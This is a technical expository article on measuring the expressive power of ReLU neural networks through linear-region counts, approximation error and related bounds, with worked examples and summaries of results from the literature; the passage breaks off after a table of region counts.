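# Measuring what neural networks can express: linear regions, tensor rank and approximation error

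## What it means to measure expressive power

A neural network computes a function from numbers to numbers, and its adjustable constants, the weights, determine which function. Its architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and which neurons feed into which, stays fixed while the weights vary. The expressive power of an architecture is the range of functions it can compute across all choices of weights. A function counts as part of this range even if no training procedure would ever find the weights that compute it, so theorems about expressive power hold regardless of training.

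The range of functions a network can express is infinite for any architecture of interest, so researchers measure its size indirectly. Some count the flat pieces that a network's output can have. Others compute the rank of a tensor (an array of numbers with several indices) associated with the network. A third group proves that a particular function is out of reach. A fourth calculates the error that remains when the best network of a given shape approximates a function. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, objected that the first three approaches take too little account of the function being approximated.

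### A network with two neurons

Most of the results concern ReLU networks ("rectified linear unit"). Each neuron forms a weighted sum t of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, t), which is t when t is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two such neurons, and an output that adds them up with weights 2 and −4:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

Below x = 0 both neurons output zero, so f is zero. Between 0 and 1/2 only the first neuron is active, and f(x) = 2x, which rises from 0 to 1. Past 1/2 both are active, and f(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x, which falls, crossing zero at x = 1. The graph is a tent with one bend for each neuron, at x = 0 and x = 1/2.

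Other weights would move the bends and change the slopes, but the output would still consist of straight pieces. Each neuron has one switching point, and between neighbouring switching points every neuron outputs either zero or a straight-line function of x. A weighted sum of straight-line functions is also a straight-line function. With two inputs a neuron switches along a line in the plane, and with n inputs along a hyperplane, so the pieces become polygons and then polyhedra. The same argument works for deeper networks, because a neuron in the second layer receives a sum that is already affine (linear plus a constant) on each piece, and replacing its negative values with zero can only divide the pieces further.

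Every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved the converse, that for every piecewise linear function there is a ReLU network that computes it. They also showed that, with one layer of neurons, a function of a single variable with p pieces needs at least p − 1 neurons, and p neurons are always enough. The tent function has three pieces, so the two neurons that compute it are the minimum.

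A linear region is a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function. The tent network has three. Definitions vary, which matters when comparing counts from different papers. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a region by which neurons are active, which can give a higher count but never a lower one. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region in the sense used here. It has two by the survey's definition, because the first neuron is active when x > 0 and the second when x < 0.

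A network's hidden layers are its layers of ReLU neurons. Its width is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, and its size is the total number of neurons, or of weights where the text says so. The tent network has one hidden layer, width 2 and size 2. Feeding its output into a second copy of the same two neurons gives a network with two hidden layers, width 2 and size 4, whose graph rises and falls twice between 0 and 1.

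Depth here always means the number of hidden layers, but papers count layers differently. Arora and colleagues include the output layer, so they call a network with one hidden layer a "2-layer" network of depth 2. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) also include the input, so the same network has three layers in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*.

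### The target and the error

The target function is the function the network should represent or approximate. In applications, we have only examples of its values. Theorists assume that it exists and belongs to some class, such as functions with bounded slopes.

Write V for the set of all functions an architecture can compute. The approximation error of a target f is the smallest distance from f to anything in V:

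error(f, V) = inf over g in V of ‖f − g‖

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring how far apart two functions are. (The infimum, inf, is the smallest value, or the limit if no g attains it.) Suppose the target is x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and the norm is the largest gap at any point. A network without hidden layers can compute only straight lines. The best one is x − 1/8, which misses by exactly 1/8 at 0, at 1/2 and at 1, with alternating signs, and no other line can improve on all three points at once. The approximation error is therefore 1/8. Now allow one hidden layer with two neurons, and choose

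g(x) = 1/50 + (4/5)·max(0, x − 1/5) + (4/5)·max(0, x − 3/5)

This function is alternately 1/50 too high and 1/50 too low at the points 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1, and its error between them is never larger. Two neurons reduce the error from 1/8 to 1/50 or less.

Whether a network can approximate a function may depend on the norm used to measure the error. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, a ReLU network of any size has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 near the jump, because its output is continuous. But its average error can be made arbitrarily small, because the network can rise from 0 to 1 within a very narrow strip.

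### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem about expressive power is the universal approximation theorem. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved a version of it for sigmoidal neurons, whose output goes from 0 to 1 as their input grows. For any continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube and any positive tolerance, some network with one hidden layer of these neurons stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the cube. Leshno and colleagues showed that, for practically any activation function (the function a neuron applies to its weighted sum), networks with one hidden layer have this universal property if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree k has degree at most k, however many terms it has. ReLU is not a polynomial, so ReLU networks with one hidden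 layer have the property.

The theorem is intuitive for ReLU networks with one input. Such a network can join points along the curve with straight segments, using one neuron for each bend, and closer points give a smaller error. For several inputs, Leshno and colleagues reduce the problem to one variable by using the fact that sums of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted combination of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function.

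The theorem cannot rank architectures because it fixes the target and the tolerance first, then lets the network be as wide as necessary. To compare two architectures, one would have to fix their sizes first and then ask which comes closer to the target. Cybenko placed no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and his proof is by contradiction, so it yields no network whose neurons one could count. At the end of the paper he asked how many neurons a given accuracy takes and which properties of the target matter. He suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of the required size with the number of inputs. Pan and Srikumar (2016) also call such results existence statements in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, and Berzal (2026) gives the same warning in a recent tutorial, *DL101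 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function exactly, matching it at every input, in any number of variables. Since ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, a third hidden layer adds no new functions, though it may greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives an explicit construction for the maximum of N inputs, with on the order of N² neurons in the first hidden layer and 2^O(N log N) in the second. Comparing the inputs in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes only about 3N neurons but needs about log₂ N hidden layers.

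### Three different questions

Much of the disagreement about expressive power comes from treating three questions as one.

One can measure expressive power by how complicated an architecture's output can be over all choices of weights, without reference to a target function. The maximum number of linear regions is one such measure. Tensor rank, which measures how intricately the output combines different groups of inputs, is for the most part another.

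One can also ask whether the architecture can compute a particular function f, exactly or to within some tolerance. Researchers address this question with impossibility proofs and with depth separations, which show that a small deep network computes f while any shallower one would have to be far larger.

One can also ask how close the architecture comes to every function in a class K. The measure is then the worst-case error, the largest value of error(f, V) as f ranges over K, and the answer is usually a rate. Mhaskar and Poggio cite a rate for networks with a single hidden layer of N neurons, whose error on a certain class of functions on a q-dimensional sphere is at most a constant times N^(−2/q). If the error shrinks at exactly that rate, halving it takes twice as many neurons when q is 2 and 1,024 times as many when q is 20.

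An architecture can be unable to compute a function exactly but still able to approximate it. Brunck and colleagues cite a proof by Mukherjee and Basu that no network with one hidden layer, however wide, computes the maximum of three inputs. By universal approximation, these networks can approximate the same function arbitrarily well on any bounded region. Neither result involves counting linear regions.

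### The objections of 2019

Mhaskar, a mathematician at Claremont Graduate University, and Poggio, at MIT, wanted to standardise the notion of expressive power and proposed measuring it by approximation error, which approximation theorists have used for more than a century. They criticise the alternatives in a few sentences of a related-work section, without proofs.

Mhaskar and Poggio wrote that the counts of linear pieces in work by Guido Montúfar and colleagues in 2014 and Thiago Serra and colleagues in 2017 overlook something, since "the optimal number of pieces ought to depend upon the function being approximated". If the target is a straight line, one piece fits it exactly and more pieces don't help. If the target is x², one piece leaves an error of 1/8, three pieces can reach 1/50, and no finite number reaches zero. The largest number of regions an architecture can produce is the same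 for both targets. Pan and Srikumar had raised a related doubt three years earlier, arguing that more regions let a network represent more complex functions, but that the count has no direct connection to how the network makes its predictions. Huchette and colleagues repeat Mhaskar and Poggio's point in their survey. Berzal, however, concludes from Montúfar's count that deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. Mhaskar and Poggio's objection would be much weaker if having too few pieces provably caused a large error on a specific target.

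Mhaskar and Poggio, referring to a 2017 paper by Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua, said of tensor rank only that its relation to function approximation is unclear. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of products of vectors that add up to it, and for a tensor with two indices it is the ordinary rank of a matrix. One reason for concern is that a small change to a matrix can lower its rank. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank two, but replacing the 0.001 with zero gives an almost identical matrix of rank one. A high rank therefore rules out an exact short formula, but doesn't by itself rule out a very good approximation by one. Whether anything like this happens with the tensors that come from deep networks is a separate question that can be settled mathematically.

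Mhaskar and Poggio's third complaint is about proofs that certain functions are hard for networks with a given graph. The graph is the network's wiring, with a node for each unit, an arrow wherever one unit's output feeds into another, and no loops. The number and width of the layers determine this graph. Mhaskar and Poggio name a 2016 paper by Matus Telgarsky and another from the same year by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir. Eldan and Shamir found a function of n variables that a network with two hidden layers can compute, but a network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons exponential in n to get within some constant error.

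The complaint is that these proofs have a target function but do not address its structure. A function of four variables might have the form h₃(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), where each h takes only two inputs. That formula has a graph with three nodes. Mhaskar and Poggio call functions built this way compositional, and their main thesis is that deep networks do better than shallow ones because their connections can match the target's graph. They grant that the hardness proofs anticipate half of this idea, since those proofs account for the network's graph. The complaint is weaker if the hard functions in those proofs also have simple graphs, as the tent function composed with itself does (two nodes in a chain).

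## The largest number of linear regions an architecture can produce

The count that Mhaskar and Poggio criticised goes back to Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*. They noticed that for a network with one hidden layer, the problem is the same as an old one in geometry, how many regions n hyperplanes can split space into, which has an exact answer. For deeper networks with several inputs, researchers have upper and lower bounds.

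### One hidden layer

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each of which switches on or off along a hyperplane. Crossing a neuron's hyperplane changes the slope of the network's output by the neuron's input weights times its output weight. The linear regions are therefore the cells between the hyperplanes, except in special cases where an output weight is zero or neurons with the same hyperplane cancel out.

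To count the cells for d = 2, add the lines one at a time. The first line cuts the plane in two. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into k stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing cell in two. The number of cells goes 2, 4, 7, 11. In d dimensions the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the earlier hyperplanes have already divided into cells, and each of those cells splits one old region. Writing r(n, d) for the largest number of regions,

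r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

The solution, usually credited to Thomas Zaslavsky (1975), is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Hyperplanes reach this number when they are in general position, the higher-dimensional version of the condition on the lines. Four neurons with two inputs give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Four neurons have 16 combinations of on and off, so five combinations never occur.

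If a single layer has n neurons and d inputs, with d at least as large as n, every combination of active and inactive neurons can occur, so the maximum number of linear regions is 2^n. If the neurons far outnumber the inputs, the maximum grows only about as fast as n^d. For example, a layer of 24 neurons with two inputs has at most 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 regions.

### How a second layer folds the input

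A neuron in the second hidden layer also switches along a hyperplane, but in the space of the first layer's outputs. In the input space, the boundary is straight inside each region of the first layer and usually bends at the borders, because the first layer applies a different affine map in each region. The boundary can also consist of separate pieces. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with one input x. The first layer has the neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x), and the second has the single neuron c = max(0, 4a + 2b − 3). For x < 0, the weighted sum in c is −1 − 2x, which is positive when x < −1/2. For x between 0 and 1, it is 2x − 1, which is positive when x > 1/2. So c switches at two points, while a first-layer neuron with one input can switch at only one.

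The tent function f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) maps the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval, and the right half onto the whole interval in reverse, like folding a strip of paper in the middle and stretching it back to its original length. Because x and 1 − x map to the same point, the later layers produce mirror-image outputs on the two halves.

Applying f twice gives four pieces, with bends at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, because f(f(x)) goes through one complete tent while f(x) rises and another while it falls. By induction, composing k copies of f gives 2^k pieces between 0 and 1. Each piece runs all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so one more copy turns it into a full rise and a full fall, doubling the number of pieces. Each copy takes one hidden layer of two neurons, since the next layer's weighted sums can combine its two outputs.

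A network with ten hidden layers and 20 neurons in all can produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. A network with one hidden layer needs 1,023 neurons to produce the same function, one for each bend.

Wider layers make more folds. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) gives explicit weights for layers of p neurons. The neurons in each layer output max(0, px), max(0, 2px − 2), max(0, 2px − 4) and so on up to max(0, 2px − 2(p − 1)). Adding these outputs with alternating signs gives a zigzag that crosses the interval p times. With p = 2 the zigzag is the tent. With p = 4 its slopes are 4, −4, 4 and −4, and L such layers produce 4^L pieces.

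### Folding several inputs

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the construction to d inputs. They divide each layer of n neurons into d groups of ⌊n/d⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down), and each group folds one coordinate into ⌊n/d⌋ segments. The folds form a grid of ⌊n/d⌋^d boxes, and the layer maps every box onto the whole unit cube. The next layer folds the cube again, so the layers' box counts multiply.

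The last hidden layer does no folding. Its hyperplanes cut the cube into r(n_L, d) regions, where n_L is the width of that layer, and every box from the earlier layers contains a small copy of the pattern. If all the widths n_1, …, n_L are at least d, the largest number of regions is therefore at least

⌊n_1/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × r(n_L, d)

A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 8 neurons can produce 16 × 16 × 37 = 9,472 linear regions. In the first layer, four neurons fold one input and four fold the other, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 squares. The second layer divides each square into 16 smaller ones, and the third cuts each of those into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 parts. A single hidden layer with the same 24 neurons produces at most 301 regions.

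This comparison slightly favours the deep network, which has 177 parameters against the single-layer network's 97. With 177 parameters, a single layer could have 44 neurons and at most 991 regions, still about a tenth of the deep network's 9,472. The difference also grows quickly as neurons are added. A fourth layer of 8 neurons multiplies the deep network's count by 16, whereas adding 8 neurons to the original single layer raises its limit from 301 to 529.

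A network needs carefully chosen weights to fold its input this neatly, but they need not be exact. Montúfar and colleagues point out that each region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights cannot destroy any region. The weights that give at least this many regions therefore fill a positive volume in the space of all weights, though that volume may be very small.

### The limit along a straight line

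An upper bound has to hold for every choice of weights. The argument for one is simplest along a straight line through the input space, and *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives it in full.

Move along the line x₀ + t·v, so that everything in the network depends on the single number t. Suppose that the outputs of one hidden layer are affine in t on each of R intervals. On any of these intervals, the weighted sum in each neuron of the next layer is a straight-line function of t, which crosses zero at most once unless it is zero throughout. A next layer of width n therefore makes at most n cuts in the interval and leaves at most n + 1 parts, so the number of intervals grows from R to at most (n + 1)R. The input itself is affine on one interval, so the whole network has at most

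(n_1 + 1) × (n_2 + 1) × … × (n_L + 1)

pieces along any line, however many inputs it has. Three layers of 8 neurons allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 pieces, and one layer of 24 allows 25.

The bound also gives a minimum network size. A network with L hidden layers needs at least L·(Q^(1/L) − 1) neurons to compute a function with Q pieces along some line, because for a fixed number of neurons the product is largest when the widths are equal. For 1,024 pieces, this means at least 1,023 neurons with one hidden layer, 62 with two, or 15 with five.

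For a network with one input, these sizes are also sufficient, because Serra and colleagues proved that the product is the exact maximum when every layer has at least three neurons. Five layers of three neurons, 15 in total, can therefore produce 1,024 pieces, while the tent construction used 20 neurons. The tent construction needs more because both neurons in a tent layer output zero to the left of x = 0. Later layers receive a constant input there, so they can't divide that interval further. Serra and colleagues choose the weights so that at least one neuron is active at every point on the line, which gives a layer of n neurons n + 1 usable intervals instead of n.

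Holstermann (2023), in *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, showed that networks with k layers of two neurons have at most 2^(k+1) − 1 pieces, far below the 3^k that the product would allow. With one neuron per layer, the output is constant outside a single interval, and each added layer can only shorten that interval, so ten layers never give more than three pieces even though the product is 1,024. Holstermann also found that, for one input, a fixed number of neurons gives the most pieces when arranged in layers of three followed by at most two layers of two.

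### Upper bounds for several inputs

The simplest upper bound on the number of linear regions in a network with N neurons is 2^N, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. For 24 neurons that is 16,777,216, which is far too high.

Serra and colleagues obtained a better bound by keeping track of dimensions. Within one region, all the layers so far act as a single affine map. If only m neurons of some layer are active there, everything after that layer depends on m numbers, and later layers cannot recover the lost dimensions. A layer of n neurons can then cut the region into at most r(n, m) parts. Combining this with a count of how many regions can have a given number of inactive neurons, they proved that the number of regions is at most the sum of

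C(n_1, j_1) × C(n_2, j_2) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j_1, …, j_L from zero upwards that satisfy three limits: j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_i − j_i for every earlier layer i. One can read j_i as the number of inactive neurons in layer i, which leaves n_i − j_i active.

They also improved the lower bound. If every layer has at least 3d neurons, ⌊n/d⌋ + 1 can replace ⌊n/d⌋ in the formula of Montúfar and colleagues, for the same reason as with one input. For 24 neurons and two inputs, the bounds of Serra and colleagues give:

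| Hidden layers | Lower bound | Upper bound | Most pieces along a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 24 | 301 | 301 | 25 |
| 2 layers of 12 | 3,871 | 6,241 | 169 |
| 3 layers of 8 | 23,125 | 50,653 | 729 |
| 4 layers of 6 | 90,112 | 234,256 | 2,401 |

The gap between the two bounds widens with depth, but when d and L are fixed and every layer has width n, both bounds grow in proportion to n^(dL).

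Montúfar and colleagues count pieces of the function itself, while Serra and colleagues count full-dimensional activation regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent and that give 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions for one network with two inputs and six neurons. They also proved that the six counts always come in the same order, with activation patterns giving the largest. The two bounds can therefore be compared, since the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues also holds for activation patterns and the upper bound of Serra and colleagues also holds for pieces of the function.

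The order of the layers matters too. A network with two inputs and layers of 8, 8 and 1 neurons has an upper bound of 2,738 regions. If the single neuron comes first, the bound falls to 82, because the later layers receive only that neuron's output and all their boundaries are parallel lines in the input plane. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect.

### When the inputs outnumber the neurons

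Depth can lower the maximum number of regions for a fixed number of neurons. Serra and colleagues compared a network with L ≥ 2 hidden layers of n neurons each with a network that has all Ln neurons in one hidden layer. If there are at least Ln inputs, the single-layer network can have more regions than the deep network can.

With eight inputs, eight neurons can produce more linear regions in one layer than in two layers of four. In one layer, their hyperplanes can divide the input space into regions for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of on and off. In two layers, some combinations are impossible. For example, where all four neurons of the first layer are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so it has one fixed pattern there instead of sixteen. The upper bound for the two-layer network is 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163.

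The result is stronger for two hidden layers: if neither is wider than the input, the network cannot have more regions than a single layer with the same total number of neurons. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so even two hidden layers of 784 neurons each cannot produce more regions than one layer of 1,568. Montúfar and colleagues had shown that deeper networks can have more regions when the number of inputs is fixed and the network grows. The two results are compatible because they cover different layer widths relative to the input. The usual statement that depth increases the number of regions exponentially leaves out this condition, which matters because many practical networks have thousands of inputs.

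Serra and colleagues hold the number of neurons fixed, which favours the shallow network by giving it more parameters. With eight inputs, the single layer of eight neurons has 81 parameters, and the two layers of four have 61.

### Convolutional and other networks

In a convolutional network, groups of neurons apply the same weights to different patches of the input. Their hyperplanes are usually not in general position, so r(n, d) can be higher than the true maximum number of regions. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the exact maximum for one convolutional layer. For example, with three inputs and three filters that each cover two neighbouring inputs, the layer has six neurons and their formula gives 40 regions, compared with 42 for six neurons with unrestricted weights. The convolutional layer has 9 parameters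 before the output, and the unrestricted layer has 24. For deeper networks, Xiong and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds, and concluded from these that convolutional networks have more regions per parameter than fully connected ones.

*Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) lists similar bounds for graph networks, maxout networks and idealised transformers. Its own result is for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable function of one variable on every connection instead of a fixed activation in every neuron. The paper assumes these functions are piecewise linear and allows each network at most Λ parameters. With d inputs and T layers, the maximum grows like Λ^(dT) for these networks and like Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉) for ReLU networks with T hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two neighbouring ReLU layers of width n need n² weights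 between them, so within the same limit a ReLU network can have very wide layers only if narrow ones separate them. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can stay narrow and use its parameters to add more bends to each function.

### What the maximum leaves open

All of these results concern the maximum number of regions over all choices of weights. For a fully connected ReLU network, this maximum depends only on the number of inputs and the widths of the layers. Mhaskar and Poggio objected that it does not depend on the target function. A particular network may have far fewer regions than its architecture allows, and Qi and colleagues note that trained networks often do. Counting the regions of a given network is also much harder than evaluating the bounds. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer.

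An architecture also cannot compute every function whose number of pieces is within its maximum. Holstermann gives an example with three pieces, whose slopes are 3 up to x = 1/3, −3 up to x = 2/3, and 3 after that. No network of width two computes this function at any depth, although two layers of two neurons can produce seven pieces. A single layer fails because its two neurons can give a non-zero slope on all three pieces only if one is active everywhere to the left of the second bend and the other everywhere to the right of the first. Both are then active on the middle piece, so its slope must be the sum of the outer two, which is 6 rather than −3.

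Holstermann therefore proposed a second measure, the largest k for which an architecture can compute every piecewise linear function with at most k regions. For five layers of three neurons and one input, Holstermann proves that k is at least 7, while the maximum number of regions is 1,024. The true k must be below 30, because the network has only 58 adjustable constants and an arbitrary function with k pieces takes 2k numbers to describe (k slopes, k − 1 bends and one height). The functions with 1,024 pieces that the network can compute are very special, because folding repeats one pattern many times. Montúfar and colleagues call this a rigidity caused by the replication, and suggest that it may help deep networks to generalise.

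A network cannot exactly compute a function with more linear pieces than its architecture allows. This maximum doesn't determine how large the error must be when a network approximates such a function, but Telgarsky answered that question for one family of zigzag targets.

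## How many regions networks have in practice

An architecture reaches its maximum number of regions only with particular weights, but training starts from random ones. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied networks with random initial weights in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They found that the average number of linear pieces along a line segment through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, even for architectures whose maximum grows exponentially with depth.

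### Why random weights give few pieces

Take a network with one input x and write each neuron's output as max(0, z(x) − b), where z(x) is the weighted sum and b is a random threshold. The neuron switches wherever z(x) = b. Over a short interval of length dx, z moves by |z′(x)|·dx, so the chance that the threshold lies in the range z passes through is ρ(z(x))·|z′(x)|·dx, where ρ is the probability density of b. The average number of switches in an interval I is therefore

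sum over all neurons of ∫ over I of E[ρ(z(x))·|z′(x)|] dx

where E is the average over the random weights. (Hanin and Rolnick's exact formula leaves out the inputs at which inactive later neurons stop the switch from affecting the output.)

If the density never exceeds B and the average slope never exceeds G, a neuron adds at most G·B bends per unit of length. This bound is the same in every layer, so bends add up across layers instead of multiplying. The tent network has 1,024 pieces after ten layers because its slopes double with each layer, which makes a late neuron's weighted sum cross its threshold many times. Random weights of the usual size keep the typical slope about the same from layer to layer.

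The formula requires the weights and thresholds to have continuous probability distributions, and the bound also requires the thresholds to be independent of the weights. For a common initialization, in which a neuron with m inputs gets weights of variance 2/m, Hanin and Rolnick prove that G is at most C·e^(C·S), where C is a constant and S is the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. S is 1 for a hundred layers of width 100 but 20 for a hundred layers of width 5, which makes the bound nearly uninformative. The result is therefore useful for deep networks only if they are also fairly wide.

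Montúfar and colleagues showed that the weights giving very many regions fill a positive volume of weight space, but not how large that volume is. A sawtooth network needs only 3n + 4 neurons to produce 2^n teeth, but most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and thresholds.

### Before and after training

Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 95 to 98%. They counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, each line had about one piece per neuron. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value.

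At one piece per neuron, random networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons average about 190 pieces along a line, while the maximum is 65³ = 274,625. Because the average is so low, fewer than one random network in 700 can reach half the maximum on a given line.

Hanin and Rolnick expected the number of regions in a plane through three training images to be about the square of the number of neurons, roughly 37,000 for this network, and they found a count of that order. With the best weights, the construction of Serra and colleagues gives the same three layers about 2.5 billion regions in a plane. For d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate is the number of neurons to the power d, regardless of depth. If it is right, deep networks with typical weights have no exponential advantage in region counts.

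*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, by Özkan and Hirsch (2026), replaces the unspecified constants with explicit ones. They assume that all parameters are independent normal variables and that the layers grow wider in fixed proportion while the depth stays the same. Given the earlier layers, a neuron's weighted sum is then a random straight line between any two neighbouring earlier bends, and one can calculate exactly how often such a line crosses zero. In the limit, a neuron in layer l adds bends at input t with density

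ρ_l(t) = √(A_l·B_l) / (π·(A_l + B_l·t²))

where A_l is the variance of its weighted sum at t = 0 and B_l is the variance of its slope. If all the variances in the model are 1, a neuron adds on average 1/2 a bend between −1 and 1 in the first layer, 1/3 in the second and 0.23 in the third. For 192 neurons this gives:

| Hidden layers | Average pieces between −1 and 1 | Maximum pieces |
|---|---|---|
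| 192 | 97 | 193 |
| 128, 64 | 86 | 8,385 |
| 64, 128 | 76 | 8,385 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69 | 274,625 |

Their simulations of the three deeper networks came within one piece of the formula. On this interval, depth lowers the average number of pieces while raising the maximum more than a thousandfold. The drop in the average depends on the interval, because the density integrates to one over the whole line in every layer. On a long enough interval, each neuron therefore contributes about one bend, which agrees with the MNIST measurements. For networks with several inputs, Özkan and Hirsch obtain the average total area of the boundaries between regions, which does not determine the number of regions.

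They also measured how training changes the number of switches, using a set of 569 breast tumours described by 30 features each. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to classify the tumours as malignant or benign, and counted the switches along straight segments between pairs of tumours held out from training. Before training, the formula predicted 47.1 switches between two malignant tumours, and the networks averaged 46.5. Training reduced the count by 24% between two malignant tumours and by 23% between two benign ones, but raised it by 19% between a malignant and a benign one. Between random points, the count fell by only 4%. The changes between tumours went in the same directions in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. In networks with three layers, the count changed most in the last layer, falling 48% between malignant tumours and rising 31% between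 the classes.

This is one small dataset, but it qualifies Mhaskar and Poggio's objection. The location of a trained network's bends depends on the target function, even if the maximum number of regions does not.

### Counting the regions of a given network

Linear regions are easy to count along a line. Qi and colleagues use a procedure based on the argument for their upper bound. They go through the layers in order and cut each interval wherever a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. For the tent function composed with itself on the interval from 0 to 1, the first layer cuts at 1/2 and the second at 1/4 and 3/4.

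The procedure counts switches, and a switch bends the output only if its effect gets through the later layers. In a wide random network it almost always does, because blocking it would require every neuron in a later layer to be off, which has probability 2^(−n) for a layer of n neurons. Özkan and Hirsch found that even in trained networks, the number of switches equalled the number of bends on nearly all of their segments.

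In a plane or a three-dimensional box, Qi and colleagues visit the regions one by one. Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each neuron. Crossing a face of the region switches one neuron on or off and leads to a neighbouring region, and the program continues until it finds no new neighbours inside the box. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, or 4 in a plane, where d is the number of inputs. This bound holds for any width and depth. The long running time therefore comes from the number of regions, which grows rapidly as inputs are added.

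For networks with many inputs, Serra and colleagues used integer programming. They give every neuron a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and impose

weighted sum = h − g, 0 ≤ h ≤ M·s, 0 ≤ g ≤ M·(1 − s)

where M is a number larger than any weighted sum that can occur. If s = 1, then g must be zero and h equals the weighted sum. If s = 0, the output h must be zero. An on–off combination belongs to a region if some input satisfies the constraints of all neurons at once, with a strictly positive output for every neuron that is on. A solver can list all such combinations, and Serra and colleagues did this for MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons.

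Listing regions is slow when there are many, so Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimate their number instead. They add random parity constraints, such as requiring an odd number of five chosen neurons to be on. Each constraint removes about half of the combinations of on and off neurons, so if some combinations usually remain after r constraints, there are probably on the order of 2^r or more. For networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting.

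### Why exact counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues showed that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is as hard as counting the cells that a set of hyperplanes cuts out, a problem already known to be intractable. One can still check quickly whether such a network has more than one region by testing whether the bends along each hyperplane cancel.

With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-complete, if regions are counted as pieces of the function. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and builds a network with n inputs. The network outputs zero everywhere except for a small bump around each corner of the unit cube whose coordinates, read as true-or-false values, make the formula true. If no assignment makes the formula true, there are no bumps and the function has a single region. A fast test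 for more than one region would therefore also show whether any such formula can be made true, and no fast method for that is known. With three or more hidden layers, it is hard even to approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

These statements apply to the worst case as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the width, so the regions can still be enumerated. This is why most measurements are made on lines and planes.

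### Harder tasks and fewer regions

Qi and colleagues used exact enumeration to study how the difficulty of a task affects the count. They placed random points in a square, gave them random labels, and trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to reproduce the labels. More points make the task harder, while the architecture and its maximum stay the same. Before training, the networks had about 1,150 regions in the square. The averages over five runs were:

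| Training points | Regions after 10,000 epochs | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
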